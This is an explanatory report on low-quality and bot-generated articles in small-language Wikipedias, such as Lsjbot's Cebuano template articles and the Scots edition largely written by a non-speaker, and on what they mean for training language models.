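# Machine-generated and low-quality articles in small-language Wikipedias as training data for language models

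## Small-language Wikipedias and why language models are trained on them

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. It started in English in January 2001, and other languages followed within months. Each language version is called an *edition* and has its own articles, its own editors and largely its own rules, rather than being a translation of the English one. As of December 2026, 348 editions are active and 16 have closed. Six of the active editions opened in 2026, including those in Magahi, a language of eastern India, and Nawat, a language of El Salvador. The Nawat edition has 266 articles so far.

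The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, lets volunteers write the articles. A committee vets proposals for new editions, asking for a recognised language code, enough difference from other languages, and enough fluent users, but nobody tests whether a contributor knows the language. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (Johnson and Lescak, 2022), written by Foundation staff, notes that most editions accept edits from people without an account, though the Portuguese edition requires one. It also reports that the English edition reserves its article-translation tool for a select few editors, while many smaller editions offer it widely. This makes bad translations easier to publish in editions that have fewer people to correct them.

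### What the article count hides

People usually rank Wikipedia editions by number of articles. The table compares each edition's article count in December 2026 with its number of active users, meaning accounts with at least one action in the past 30 days.

| Edition | Articles | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,229 | 252,465 | 29 |
| Hebrew | 410,387 | 6,505 | 63 |
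| Yorùbá | 41,392 | 69 | 600 |
| Ladin | 183,277 | 44 | 4,200 |
| Waray | 1,267,104 | 64 | 19,800 |
| Cebuano | 6,116,383 | 203 | 30,100 |

The Wikipedia in Waray, a language of the Philippines, has three times as many articles as the Hebrew edition and about a hundredth of the active users. It has so many articles because *bots*, programs that make edits automatically, created most of them. Bots also created most of the articles in the Cebuano edition. Bots have worked on Wikipedia since 2002, often on chores such as fixing spelling or undoing vandalism, but some create articles. Such a bot takes a database of, say, towns and their populations, and inserts each entry into sentences that its programmer wrote once. The result is a *template article*, which is usually also a *stub*, a very short article, often of one to three sentences.

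Large editions have template articles too. Johnson and Lescak recall that a 2005 comparison of editions excluded English because 36,000 bot-made articles on places would have biased the statistics, and many of those articles have hardly changed since. But 36,000 articles are about half a percent of today's English edition, while the Waray edition contains little besides template articles.

A high article count does not mean that an edition has many readers, either. About 3.6 million people speak Waray, but in traffic figures archived in 2018, less than 8% of the Waray edition's page views came from the Philippines and about 35% came from China. In 2021, 90% of Wikipedia views from the Philippines went to the English edition.

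For quality, Wikimedia's own statistics include a score named depth, which *List of Wikipedias* defines as

depth = (edits ÷ articles) × (non-article pages ÷ articles) × (1 − stub ratio)

with the warning that it "does not refer to academic quality". Non-article pages include user pages and help pages. The stub ratio, despite its name, does not count stubs. Waray's totals for October 2026 (7.74 million edits, 1.267 million articles, 2.87 million pages of all sorts) reproduce its published depth only if the ratio is the share of articles among all pages: 6.11 × 1.266 × 0.559 ≈ 4.32. Tagalog, a related language, scores 143. The gap is informative, but what it measures is how much activity surrounds the articles, and a bot's edits count like anyone else's.

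In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) filtered every edition except English with tools that developers normally reserve for messy web pages. One filter removes characters from scripts foreign to the language, and others remove identical and nearly identical articles. They then sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived. An edition's size predicted little about its tier. The best tier included 113 editions in languages with the least data, while Arabic, with 1.3 million articles, fell to the second tier, Swedish and Vietnamese to the third, and Cebuano to the lowest. However, these filters detect only repetition and foreign scripts, so a small edition full of bad but varied translations could be in the best tier.

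The article count has also misled researchers. Joshi and colleagues' 2020 classification of the world's languages by available data uses the number of Wikipedia articles to measure how much plain text each language has. By that measure, Cebuano is among the better-supplied languages.

### Why model builders want this text

A language model gets most of its grasp of language from *pretraining*. The training program hides the next word of a passage (or, in some models, a word in the middle), the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true word more likely next time. The program repeats this across a large body of text, called the corpus. The procedure doesn't distinguish correct usage from error, so it makes the errors in the corpus more probable too.

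A few thousand strange sentences make little difference among trillions of words of English, but they matter much more in a *low-resource language*, one with little digital text available for training. The number of speakers doesn't affect the definition, so Waray can qualify despite having millions. The entire Northern Sámi Wikipedia has nearly 8,000 articles and roughly 400,000 words, about the length of a handful of novels.

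Developers download a *dump*, a copy of all articles in an edition, and run a script to remove the formatting codes. Johnson and Lescak found that almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models include every article, regardless of quality or subject, while datasets for testing models often use only good articles.

Wikipedia attracts AI developers partly because its Creative Commons licence permits both commercial and non-commercial use. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* gives free availability and quality as reasons they rely on it. The Foundation's paid plans add daily snapshots, live updates and technical support, but the text itself is free. Copyright disputes have made freely licensed text more valuable. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, reported on two groups that had built training corpora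 solely from public-domain or permissively licensed text. One was the French startup PleIAs, which built Common Corpus.

The range of languages matters too. The AI Alliance, a consortium that promotes open AI development, recommends Wikimedia's data because it covers over 300 languages and is "often written by native speakers". Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, found that the other 35 editions cite 2.3 million research publications that the English edition does not. This supports training on languages other than English, but the support is weaker for the small editions, because the larger of the 35 tended to contribute a higher share of citations found nowhere else.

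Wikipedia's reputation is another reason to train on it. The Foundation calls it "one of the highest-quality datasets in the world for training AI", according to The Decoder's *Wikipedia calls for fair licensing as AI companies rely on its content*. Developers evidently agree, since some clean web text by keeping the pages that most resemble Wikipedia. Tatariya and colleagues consider the assumption of quality generally reliable for English and some other well-resourced languages, but they dispute extending it to the rest. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) needed sentences from "featured" articles, the grade that editors give their best work. The supply of good articles limited which languages it could include, and lower-resource languages had fewer.

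Even so, general web text can be worse. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used corpus of web pages in 101 languages. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine-translated, judging by web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. To a developer, a Wikipedia edition with human editors, such as the Yiddish one with its 15,860 articles, looks like the safer source and sometimes is.

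### Four kinds of polluted text

Text in a Wikipedia edition is *polluted* if it repeats a template, does not reflect how people really use the language, mistranslates its source, or is in another language.

Bots produce the most articles. In Pangasinan, another language of the Philippines, Tatariya and colleagues found template articles on the country's regions that differ only in names and figures.

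Some articles are written by people who do not know the language, and the Scots edition is the best-known case. According to earlier research cited by Tatariya and colleagues, non-native writers also wrote most of the Yorùbá and Twi editions, both in West African languages, and left out the accents and other marks that speakers need.

*Machine translation*, whether by a dedicated translator or a general language model, is a growing source of articles in small-language Wikipedias. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles from many editions and flagged 13.3% as the product of bots or Wikipedia's translation tool. In Swahili, it flagged 44 of 106 articles (41.5%). The paper identified bots partly by account names ending in "bot". Its flags indicate an article's origin, not its quality, so they don't distinguish a translation that an editor carefully corrected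 from one that nobody read. The Greenlandic edition, which closed in September 2025, is a much more severe example. Even a correct translation may contain *translationese*, wording and grammar that mark a text as translated.

Finally, some pages contain placeholders or untranslated text. Many Yorùbá pages consist of the single word *Ìtokasí* ("Reference"), and the Assamese article on Alexander Fleming is mostly copied directly from the English one.

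### Four faults that need different tests

Articles with the same origin can have different faults. A translated article may be accurate but clumsily written, or it may read well but make false claims. It helps to distinguish four faults, because a test for one will miss the others.

Repetition is the easiest fault to find. In the Dagbani edition, 48 pages about places in northern Ghana contain the same sentence, which does not name the place. A program can find such pages by comparing articles, and the person running it does not need to read Dagbani. The problem with the Pangasinan articles on regions is that they train a model on the same few sentences repeatedly, though they may well be grammatical and match the census.

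"Wrong language" covers both text in some other language and text that no speaker would write. The Fleming article is an example, though it has no repetition and presumably no more factual errors than its English original. Software can detect it because English and Assamese use different scripts. Checking the script would not find an English passage in a Yorùbá article, because both languages use the Latin alphabet. Language identification software, which decides what language a document is in, may not solve this, because most of the programs that cover all of Wikipedia's languages were trained partly on Wikipedia. When the language is right but the grammar is broken, a competent speaker has to read the text.

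A speaker's approval of an article doesn't show that it is accurate. A native writer can produce an original, idiomatic article that is untrue, and filters for duplicates or foreign scripts will not catch it. Johnson and Lescak link this risk to the diversity of an edition's editors. A diverse community seems to help an edition stay neutral, and where neutrality fails, articles on history and politics can become highly problematic. Small communities are less diverse almost by definition. The only way to find false statements is to check them against sources outside the edition.

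A Wikipedia edition's choice of subjects can be skewed even when every article is sound. The Northern Sámi edition has many articles about towns around the world, most of them created automatically, so a model trained on it gets a lot of Northern Sámi text about foreign towns and correspondingly little about anything else. Translation skews an edition towards subjects that another edition, often the English one, already covers. A shortage of sources in the language also skews coverage, because it makes writers rely more on outsiders' accounts of their own region. Detecting these skews requires sorting the whole edition by subject and deciding what a reasonable mix would be.

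### The decisions, in order

A developer using such a dump first has to identify which kinds of polluted text it contains, since that determines which faults to look for. The second step is to trace where else the edition's text has been used, because cleaning the dump achieves little if an uncleaned copy remains in the web corpus used alongside it or in the pretraining data of the model being adapted. The third step is to measure how much of the edition is affected, in words as well as articles, because thousands of stubs may hold less text than a few hundred long pages.

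Filtering makes sense only after that, because every deletion from a small edition removes text that may have no replacement. To judge whether the filtering was worthwhile, the developer has to test the finished model's language, its knowledge and the values it expresses, ideally against a model trained on the raw edition. The last decision is whether to help repair the edition itself, because cleaning only a private copy leaves the same articles in place for the next dump.

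## Articles generated by template bots: Cebuano and similar editions

The most prolific writer on Wikipedia is Lsjbot, a program by Sverker Johansson, a Swedish physicist with a degree in linguistics who edits Wikipedia as Lsj. Popular Science's *This Bot Has Written More Wikipedia Articles Than Anybody* reported that the bot had written 2.7 million articles by July 2014, or 8.5% of all articles on Wikipedia. By January 2019 it had written about 9.5 million. It wrote in Swedish, Waray and, above all, Cebuano, which about 20 million people speak, mostly in the southern Philippines.

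### From database record to article

In *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*, Wilson reports Johansson's description of his method. Johansson picks a subject area and looks for machine-readable databases on it. For places he chose GeoNames, a free database of about nine million geographical features, and for species the Catalogue of Life, which collects species names from specialist databases. He then writes sentences with gaps for the facts. The bot fills the gaps from one database record, adds categories, links to other articles and a box of key figures, and saves the page to Wikipedia.

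Phiddian (2025), in *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot*, writes that the bot has "a few hundred sentence templates" and checks which information is available before it uses one, so articles are longer when more information is available. Johansson chose Cebuano because it is his wife's native language. He is not fluent, so she helped him write the templates.

OPUS, a public collection of texts paired with translations, contains some of the finished articles. One describes Cayo Rabihorcado, a Cuban island with the GeoNames number 3542958. Its box of key figures lists the province (Las Tunas), the elevation (4 m), the coordinates and the area (0.63 km²). Another describes Pine Lake in Canada, GeoNames number 6105085, and lists a county as well as a province. These are the opening sentences of both, with the words that differ in bold:

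| Cayo Rabihorcado | Pine Lake | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Pulo** ang **Cayo Rabihorcado** sa **Kuba**. | **Lanaw** ang **Pine Lake** sa **Kanada**. | Cayo Rabihorcado is an island in Cuba. / Pine Lake is a lake in Canada. |
| Nahimutang ni sa lalawigan sa **Las Tunas**, | Nahimutang ni sa **kondado sa Frontenac County ug** lalawigan sa **Ontario**, | It lies in the province of Las Tunas, / in the county of Frontenac County and province of Ontario, |
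| sa habagatan-sidlakang bahin sa nasod, | sa habagatan-sidlakang bahin sa nasod, | in the south-eastern part of the country, |
| **600** km sa **habagatan-sidlakan** sa **Havana** ang ulohan sa nasod. | **110** km sa **habagatan-kasadpan** sa **Ottawa** ang ulohan sa nasod. | 600 km south-east of Havana, / 110 km south-west of Ottawa, the country's capital. |

Of the 32 words on Pine Lake, 19 appear in the same order in the Cuban text, and most of the other 13 are names, numbers and directions. The Cuban article then gives the island's area, length (1.6 km) and width (1.4 km), and describes the land as very flat.

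Besides copying data, the bot evidently calculates the distance and direction to the capital from the coordinates. Anders, a supporter of the bot in the Swedish edition, wrote in September 2015 that for the geography articles the bot also looked for a nearby lake, a mountain and the nearest major town. Several of the Cebuano articles in OPUS cite NASA data for temperature, rainfall or population density, and one cites a digital model of the Earth's surface.

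Species articles vary even less. The Waray Wikipedia's article on the mosquito *Culex univittatus* has three sentences, which state that Theobald described the species in 1901, that it belongs to the genus *Culex* and the family Culicidae, and that it has no listed subspecies. The text of the article on *Culex okinawae* differs only in the describer, the year and the species name, which occurs twice. The other 28 words are identical. The name *Culex okinawae* has 61 footnotes attached, so the number of citations is a poor measure of how much work went into an article.

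These articles are easy to identify from the original pages. The Swedish ones have a tag, *Robotskapad* ("robot-created"), and the Cebuano geography articles have footnotes with the date the bot downloaded the GeoNames database. The page history shows which account created each article. A script that reduces a dump to plain sentences removes most of this information, so it makes sense to label the template articles before running it.

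The English half of OPUS needs checking too. In three of the articles, it translates both *kinabasaan* ("wettest") and *kinaugahan* ("driest") as "wettest", so the article on an Australian marine park gives both June and October as the wettest month. A translation system trained on those pairs would learn the wrong meaning of *kinaugahan*, even though the Cebuano sentences are correct.

### How Cebuano reached six million articles

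Bots dominated the Cebuano edition before Lsjbot existed. The edition opened in June 2005 and had 1,400 articles in November 2006. Over the following months, another bot added some ten thousand articles on French communes. Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine editions, told Phiddian it was embarrassing to have thousands of articles on French communes and few on anything that concerned Cebuano speakers. Lsjbot began work in December 2012, when the edition had about 30,000 articles.

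| Date | Articles in the Cebuano edition |
|---|---|
| February 2007 | 26,511 |
| February 2013 | 100,000 |
| July 2014 | 1,000,000 |
| February 2016 | 2,000,000 |
| February 2017 | 4,000,000 |
| August 2017 | 5,000,000 |
| October 2021 | 6,000,000 |
| November 2026 | 6,116,266 |

Wilson reported that, as of February 2020, Lsjbot had created 5,331,028 of the Cebuano edition's 5,378,570 articles, or 99.12%. All other editors, including other bots, had created the remaining 47,542. No human was among the ten most active editors. In November 2026 the edition had 245 active users.

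The subject matter shifted from species to places during the expansion. In July 2015, 95.8% of the articles were about living things and 3.3% about towns and other settlements. The bot then began generating articles from GeoNames, and by Phiddian's figures the edition ended up with about two million articles on plants and animals and four million on places. A corpus built from a 2015 dump therefore consists almost entirely of species descriptions, while one built from a 2018 dump mostly describes lakes, hills, islands and villages. Assessing an older Cebuano model thus depends on knowing the date of the dump it was trained on.

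### Where the errors come from

Johansson told Phiddian that the bot "doesn't invent anything". Lim agreed that the translations are open to debate but considered the underlying facts true. As far as anyone knows, most of the figures are correct, but errors can still come from the database, the sentence, or the way the bot combines the two.

The best-documented case is the article on an Australian butterfly, *Erysichton elaborata*, that took the Swedish edition past one million articles in June 2013. Newspapers in several countries mentioned it. In the comments on The Signpost's *The Swedish Wikipedia's controversial two-millionth article* (2015), an editor called Fram pointed out that no butterfly had ever properly had that name. Thomas Pennington Lucas had named the insect *Lycaena elaborata*, and later specialists put it in the genus *Erysichton* under another species name. The name in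 the article combined the new genus with the old species name.

A second editor, Plantdrew, traced the false name to an outdated record in the Catalogue of Life. The Catalogue had copied the record in 2005 from LepIndex, a database of butterfly and moth names, and listed it as only "provisionally accepted". LepIndex updated its record in 2011, but the Catalogue still had the old copy when Lsjbot used it in 2013. The bot then cited LepIndex, which it had not consulted. The article kept its title for two years, until the discussion in the Signpost led a Swedish editor to merge it into another. That editor disputed the claim that nobody had cared, saying that the article had described the confused naming and that people had discussed it at length. The false name also appeared on other reference sites, though they may have taken it from the Catalogue.

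Place databases have similar faults. In *How should we deal with a feature that was double-mapped*, J asked fellow volunteers at OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, about a New York park with two entries in Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's shared database of facts. One entry used the everyday name, Red Hook Park. The other came from a Cebuano article under the name in a US government register, Red Hook Recreational Area. GeoNames applied the name Red Hook Park to a different place, Coffey Park, and the Cebuano edition had an article with the same mistake. Both errors reached Wikidata because it imported an entry for every Wikipedia article. A volunteer then linked one of the entries to the map.

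Some errors may arise when a bot combines correct records for different places. In 2018, an editor reported on *Tubaan*, Cebuano Wikipedia's discussion page, that the article on Trachóni, a village in the Nicosia district of Cyprus, seemed to give the population of a village with the same name in the Limassol district. A list of places called Trachóni included the Nicosia village twice, and the Limassol village apparently had no article.

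Mistakes in the templates spread much further, because each one recurs wherever the bot uses the sentence. "The county of Frontenac County" in the table above repeats "county" because the template supplies the word and the database name already includes it. "The state of State of South Australia" and "the county of Montrose County" have the same problem. The article on the plant *Veronica alaskensis* lists its describers as "M.M.Mart.Ort. ug Amp; Albach". *Ug* means "and", and "Amp;" is left over from the HTML code for an ampersand. The article on Cayo Rabihorcado gives its area as "0.63 km2 (0 sq mi)", because the conversion rounds to a whole number.

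Other sentences are grammatical but don't fit their subject. The Far West Coast Marine Park lies off the south coast of Australia, but its Cebuano article places it in the centre of the country, with the nearest sea to the south-east, and says that few people live there. The bot has treated a stretch of water as land. A duplicate filter would catch the article because it is repetitive, but a grammar or script check would not.

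Volunteers also found grammatical errors in many of the Cebuano articles. Phiddian attributes the errors to imperfect translation. Templates can be hard even for fluent writers, because the words around a gap may have to change with whatever fills it. Érica Azzellini, who helped make a tool that drafts Portuguese articles from Wikidata, gave Wilson the example of "this person was a film director". In Portuguese, the sentence's form depends on the director's sex, so Azzellini used a construction that avoids the choice.

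Finally, the data behind these articles go out of date. The Cebuano article on Montrose Lions Park in Colorado rests on a GeoNames record last updated in January 2006, which the bot downloaded in February 2017. The record's age hardly matters for the park's elevation, 1,764 metres, but outdated data do matter for populations and species names. In a comment on *Bot-created Wikipedia articles covered in the Wall Street Journal* (The ed17, 2014), an editor complained that the species databases the bots use list everything anyone has ever described, whether or not specialists still accept it, and that nobody maintains the articles afterwards.

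Johansson's answer to all these errors was to run the bot again. This works well for template faults, because correcting one sentence can repair a million articles, which no group of human editors could do, but somebody has to notice the fault first. The ed17 and Tony1 (2013), in *Swedish Wikipedia's millionth article leads to protests*, asked what would happen if errors were too irregular for a bot to fix and an edition had too few people to fix them by hand. The butterfly is such an error, and it went uncorrected for two years in an edition with far more editors than Cebuano has. Lsjbot has also been largely inactive since 2021, so someone else would now have to do the second run.

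### Are the articles worth reading?

Johansson thinks people should not spend time on work that a machine does equally well. In 2013 he told the Signpost that people should "let the machines do the grunt work" and leave to humans whatever needs real intelligence. He also thinks a bot is less likely than a tired person to introduce mistakes into thousands of similar entries. He didn't accept that his articles lowered the standard in Cebuano, and invited critics to compare them with the handwritten article on animals, which he considered worse. Wilson offers some support, reporting that another administrator drew a random sample of 1,000 Lsjbot articles and that most of those Wilson's outlet reviewed were "surprisingly well constructed". Wilson doesn't say how the reviewers judged this or whether any of them knew Cebuano.

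He also argued that the bot corrects a bias, since Wikipedia's articles are "mainly written by young, white, male nerds and reflect male interests". A bot covers every species and mountain in its database. The Swedish edition's two-millionth article was on Iro, a mountain in South Sudan, and the only articles the Signpost could find on the subject were by Lsjbot. One photographer noted that two snail species from an English-speaking island had illustrated articles in Swedish, Cebuano and Waray but none in English.

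The bot covers neglected subjects, but its source databases have gaps and biases. According to Anders, Johansson's group left out regions where the GeoNames data were poor, and dropped the wells of the Bahraini desert largely because it knew too little about them. For Macedonia, the bot produced more than 10,000 articles, about ten times as many as the English edition had. Researchers have used the Cebuano articles as a baseline for studying how the English edition portrays Australia. Systematic lists suit that comparison well, but they are much less useful to a Cebuano reader who wants to know about Cebu.

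Achim Raschka, a prominent editor of the German edition, objected that the articles contain almost nothing. A typical species article gives little beyond the species' existence and classification, and omits where it lives and what it does. Raschka cited Denis Diderot, who apologised in the *Encyclopédie* for an entry on a Brazilian plant about which he knew only that it was a plant and grew in Brazil. In an example from OPUS, the English text on *Trechus terrabravensis*, a beetle of the Azores, describes its habitat under a dense carpet of moss and ferns in humid native forests at 500 to 1,000 metres. The Cebuano text names the describers, the year, the genus and the family.

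Supporters replied that a stub gives people something to build on. Adding a photograph or a sentence is easier than starting a page, and many well-developed bird articles in the English edition were started by a bot called Polbot. Johansson hoped for the same in Cebuano and Waray. He wrote in 2013 that neither edition had enough articles to attract readers or enough readers to supply editors, and that his bot might break this cycle. "Possibly that's a vain hope," he added. Sky Harbor, an editor familiar with both editions, expected the stubs to remain stubs forever because each edition had at most one active editor to expand them.

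Sky Harbor was largely right. By 2025 the Cebuano edition was getting tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines. The Tagalog edition, with under 1% as many articles, got about two million, and the English edition more than 100 million. Johansson told Phiddian that he retired the bot partly because the edition had failed to attract readers and editors, and partly because of the controversy. The figures don't prove that the articles drove anyone away. Lim blames the low readership of all the Philippine editions on a colonial history that devalued the local languages. But Vermont, a veteran administrator, thinks the mass of stubs discouraged people from writing articles.

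The articles are less useful as training data than they are to readers. Someone who looks up Pine Lake sees one page and doesn't notice that its sentences come from a template, but a model trains on all six million articles, in which the same sentences recur.

### What the editions did about their bots

Communities had faced this decision before Lsjbot. In 2007 bots added more than 100,000 articles each to the editions in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, and Volapük, a constructed language from 19th-century Germany. Lombard's editors later banned new automated articles for a time and deleted most of the existing ones, which left about 31,000 in 2014. Volapük still had around 120,000 that year. The Tagalog edition also grew through bots and peaked at about 80,000 articles. Lim considers the competition for numbers among Philippine editions a "race to the bottom". Lim and other editors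 have since removed short articles, and about 51,000 remained in November 2026.

Editors of the Swedish edition agreed to Lsjbot before its main run. Johansson took the idea from the Dutch edition, an editor raised it on the Swedish discussion page in early 2012, and the great majority of respondents supported it. After trials on birds and sponges, the bot had written about 454,000 of the edition's articles by June 2013. The geography run took the edition's total to nearly 3.8 million before it stopped in November 2016. By then "opinions shifted", Johansson told Wilson. Editors had come to object to shallow, duplicate and outdated articles, and deletions overtook new pages. The edition now has about 2.63 million articles, over a million fewer than at its peak, so a Swedish dump from 2016 is a very different corpus from one made in 2026.

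Johansson stopped creating articles in the Waray edition because its editors could not agree on whether to allow them, and the edition has so few editors that nobody has removed the existing ones. Vietnamese editors also used scripts to pass a million articles, but their edition had more human activity. In 2014 its depth, a statistic that combines edits and non-article pages, was 18, compared with 11 for Swedish, under 10 for Waray and Cebuano, and 90 for German.

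In 2013, opponents also proposed a ban on the excessive use of bot-written articles across all Wikimedia projects. A 2018 proposal to delete the whole Cebuano edition and start again attracted little support, and the Philippine Wikimedia community strongly opposed it. Deletion would have destroyed the articles written by people along with the bot's. There was also no general rule against bot-written articles. A Foundation spokesperson told Wilson that each community decides for itself what bots may do. The English edition has largely forbidden bots to write content since 2010, but its rules don't apply to the Cebuano edition.

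The edition therefore kept its articles, and a small group of Filipino volunteers began improving them, sometimes with Johansson. Irvin Sto. Tomas, a member of the Philippine community, told Phiddian that the job is too big for volunteers alone.

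## Articles by writers who do not know the language: Scots

Template articles are easy to find because they repeat the same wording. The bad articles in the Scots edition were harder to find because a person had typed thousands of varied articles in something that was not really Scots.

Scots is a Germanic language of Lowland Scotland, closely related to English. The 2011 census counted 1.5 million speakers, and UNESCO lists the language as vulnerable. Some people regard it as a dialect of English, and that old dispute affected reactions to the Scots Wikipedia. The edition opened in June 2005 and had 5,000 articles by November 2010.

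### The editor and the Reddit post

In 2013 a twelve-year-old American who spoke no Scots began contributing to the Scots Wikipedia. Over the next seven years the editor wrote tens of thousands of pages and became an administrator, able to delete pages and block accounts. The Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) dates the editing to 2008–2018, but it also says the editor was 12 at the start and 19 in August 2020, which implies a start in about 2013.

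On 25 August 2020 a Reddit user from Ulster, Ultach, posted about the Scots edition on a forum for Scotland. According to Gizmodo, Ultach had checked the edit history to find out who wrote such bad articles, and one account kept appearing. Ultach complained, in a passage quoted by The Mary Sue, that the edition "uses almost no Scots vocabulary" and always follows English grammar, and that people who deny Scots is a language cite it as evidence. In the harshest part of the post, quoted in Boing Boing's *Almost every article on the Scots version of Wikipedia* (2020), Ultach said the editor had possibly done Scots more damage than anyone in history, because so much false Scots would drown out genuine writing or lead others to "correct" genuine writing to match it.

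Robert McColl Millar, professor of linguistics and Scottish language at the University of Aberdeen, said the articles showed very limited knowledge of Scots, modern or older. He told Verdict, a technology news site, that hobbyists often mean well but rarely help native speakers, and that their work lets detractors say a variety "isn't a 'real' language". He thought it a pity that the editor had relied on print and online resources, some of them dubious, without asking native speakers. Matthew Fitt, who translated the first Harry Potter book into Scots, was more sympathetic and said that a young American editing in Scots showed the language was more than a parochial dialect.

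The editor apologised within days. Paul's *US Teenager Left ‘Devastated’ After Scots Wikipedia Translation* quotes the statement, in which the editor said they would accept the deletion of every article and a permanent ban, and asked only that people stop harassing them and their friends. Verdict thought the editor had acted in good faith, and the Scots Language Centre thought they genuinely wanted to promote the language.

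### A third, or almost half?

Headlines said the teenager had written "most" or "almost every" article on Scots Wikipedia, which had about 60,000 articles at the time. The counts in the stories under those headlines are lower, and they don't all measure the same thing.

Gizmodo's figure of "roughly a third", or about 20,000, refers to articles that the account had created and edited. Daring Fireball's *Most of Scottish Wikipedia Was Written by an American* (2020) quotes Vice's figure of well over 23,000 articles written, or 38%. Paul's figure of about 27,000, or 45%, is the basis for "almost half". Wordsworth (2020), in *The hijacking of the Scots language*, gives "a fifth or even a half", a range that includes all these estimates.

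Verdict counted over 100,000 edits by the editor, including expansions of other people's pages, and inferred that the editor had probably affected a majority of pages. This is possible, but the number of edits does not give the number of pages, because an editor can save the same page many times. Vice reported over 200,000 edits, and neither article explains the difference.

For someone training a model, the useful figure would be the share of words that the editor wrote, which nobody reported. These numbers only approximate it, because an article the editor started may since have been rewritten competently, and one that somebody else started may be mostly the editor's prose.

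### English sentences with Scots spellings

Ultach thought the editor wrote each entry in English, looked up each word in an online Scots dictionary, and kept the English word if the dictionary had no equivalent. The phrases below come from the articles on villages and on the Minotaur, two of Ultach's examples. The last column gives one possible rewording in more idiomatic Scots, not a quotation.

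| In the article | In English | More idiomatic Scots |
|---|---|---|
| larger than a hamlet but smawer than a toun | larger than a hamlet but smaller than a town | bigger nor a clachan but smawer nor a toun |
| rangin frae a few hunder tae a few thoosand | ranging from a few hundred to a few thousand | frae twa-three hunder tae twa-three thoosand |
| The Minotaur dwelt at the centre o the Labyrinth | The Minotaur dwelt at the centre of the Labyrinth | The Minotaur bade in the middle o the Labyrinth |

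The first two columns match word for word, in the same order. Several of the spellings, such as *toun*, *hunder* and *thoosand*, are ordinary Scots, but the phrases use none of the words or constructions that set Scots apart from English. Scots can use *nor* for "than" in a comparison, *clachan* for a hamlet, *twa-three* for "a few", and *bide* (past tense *bade*) for living somewhere. A single English choice proves little, since Scots speakers say "than" as well. The writer's ignorance of Scots shows in paragraph after paragraph that uses the English option wherever one is available.

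For comparison, the organiser of the first event to repair the edition wrote about the affair in Scots, in the Scots Language Centre's *Anent the Scots Wikipedia an Sunday’s editathon*. The piece sets out "whit a hink anent the hale hing" (what I think about the whole thing), and the organiser "willnae mention" the editor's name, so as to "jouk" (dodge) causing any more trouble. Word-by-word conversion from English tends not to produce the negative ending *-nae*, *anent* for "about" or *jouk*. The spelling is also odder than anything in the Minotaur article, because the writer spells "think" and "thing" as they pronounce them. Scots has no compulsory standard spelling, so unusual spelling is not evidence of a fake.

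An outsider can easily mistake good Scots for nonsense. Paul, a reporter, gives the edition's article on "Scotched English" as an example of sentences that make little or no sense. The article defines the term as "staundart Ingles that's been buskit for tae mak it leuk lik Scots", which means standard English dressed up to look like Scots. The definition is clear, and *buskit* ("dressed") and *for tae mak* ("to make") make it much more idiomatic than the text on the Minotaur. It evidently describes the edition's main fault accurately, but Paul took it for an example of that fault.

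### Why nobody stopped it

The Scots Language Centre says that members of the Scots community had been pointing out for years that something was wrong with the edition. In 2008, five years before the American started, the literary editor of *Scotland on Sunday* called its Scots convoluted at best and a parody at worst. In 2014, Jane C. Hu wrote in Slate that it read like a transcript of someone speaking English in a Scottish accent, and reported that one Wikipedia editor had proposed closing the edition, believing it was a practical joke.

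These complaints were hard to separate from hostility to Scots itself. A Conservative politician dismissed the edition in 2008 as a cheap attempt at creating a language, while the director of the Dictionary of the Scots Language welcomed its growth as an answer to people who run Scots down. Critics who said the articles were not in real Scots could therefore sound like people who said Scots was not a real language, though only the first complaint was a reason to fix the articles. The 2008 criticism also means that one account cannot be responsible for all the bad Scots.

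The Scots edition had few people who could have fixed these articles. The Herald reported complaints of next to no input from native speakers. Scots speakers can also read the English edition, so they had little practical need to visit the Scots one. Editors lacked the ordinary reasons to revert the articles, which were not vandalism and took their facts from English text. The person writing them was an active administrator and so was the person best placed to delete poor pages.

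### The clean-up

Over 100 volunteers, many of them Scots speakers, quickly offered to rewrite articles, and Michael Dempster, the Scots Language Centre's director, brought them together with Wikipedia's editors. Rivero (2020), in *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem*, counted 74 members in a new Facebook group and reported plans for a first group editing session, or "editathon", on 30 August. Editors debated whether to delete the entire edition and start again. Some believed reverting the text could take years, and an administrator told Verdict that they were considering mass deletion of the one editor's articles.

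Editors seem to have cleaned up the edition mainly by deleting articles. They removed most of the articles in question, and the edition shrank from about 60,000 articles in August 2020 to about 40,000 in 2021. At the end of November 2026 it had 34,043 articles and three administrators. The total fall of about 26,000 is close to the higher estimates of how many articles the editor wrote, though editors may have deleted other people's pages too. Thomas (2021), in *Scots Wiki*, describes an impressive volume of work by speakers and editors after the crisis. Thomas, who was Scotland coordinator for Wikimedia UK, a charity that supports Wikipedia's volunteers, also stressed care for volunteers, who are "real people behind keyboards".

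As with Cebuano, the date of the dump matters. A Scots dataset from early 2020 includes the articles one person wrote without knowing the language, and one from 2022 or later includes far fewer of them. The remaining articles are not necessarily in good Scots, because deleting one person's articles does not check the quality of anyone else's.

### Why standard filters miss it

The usual cleaning tools would have kept nearly all of this text. Deduplication would not remove the articles, because they differ from one another as much as the English originals they follow. A script filter would not remove them either, because Scots and English share an alphabet, and a bot flag would not apply because the account belonged to a person.

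A filter for English looks more promising, since the sentences are basically English. Tatariya and colleagues tried one on other editions, but it removed too much and misclassified text in some Creoles and pidgins, including Naija (Nigerian Pidgin). Genuine Scots is so similar to English that a filter might well delete it along with the false Scots. Language identification software trained on this edition, by contrast, will identify the false Scots as Scots. Paul reported that worry at the time.

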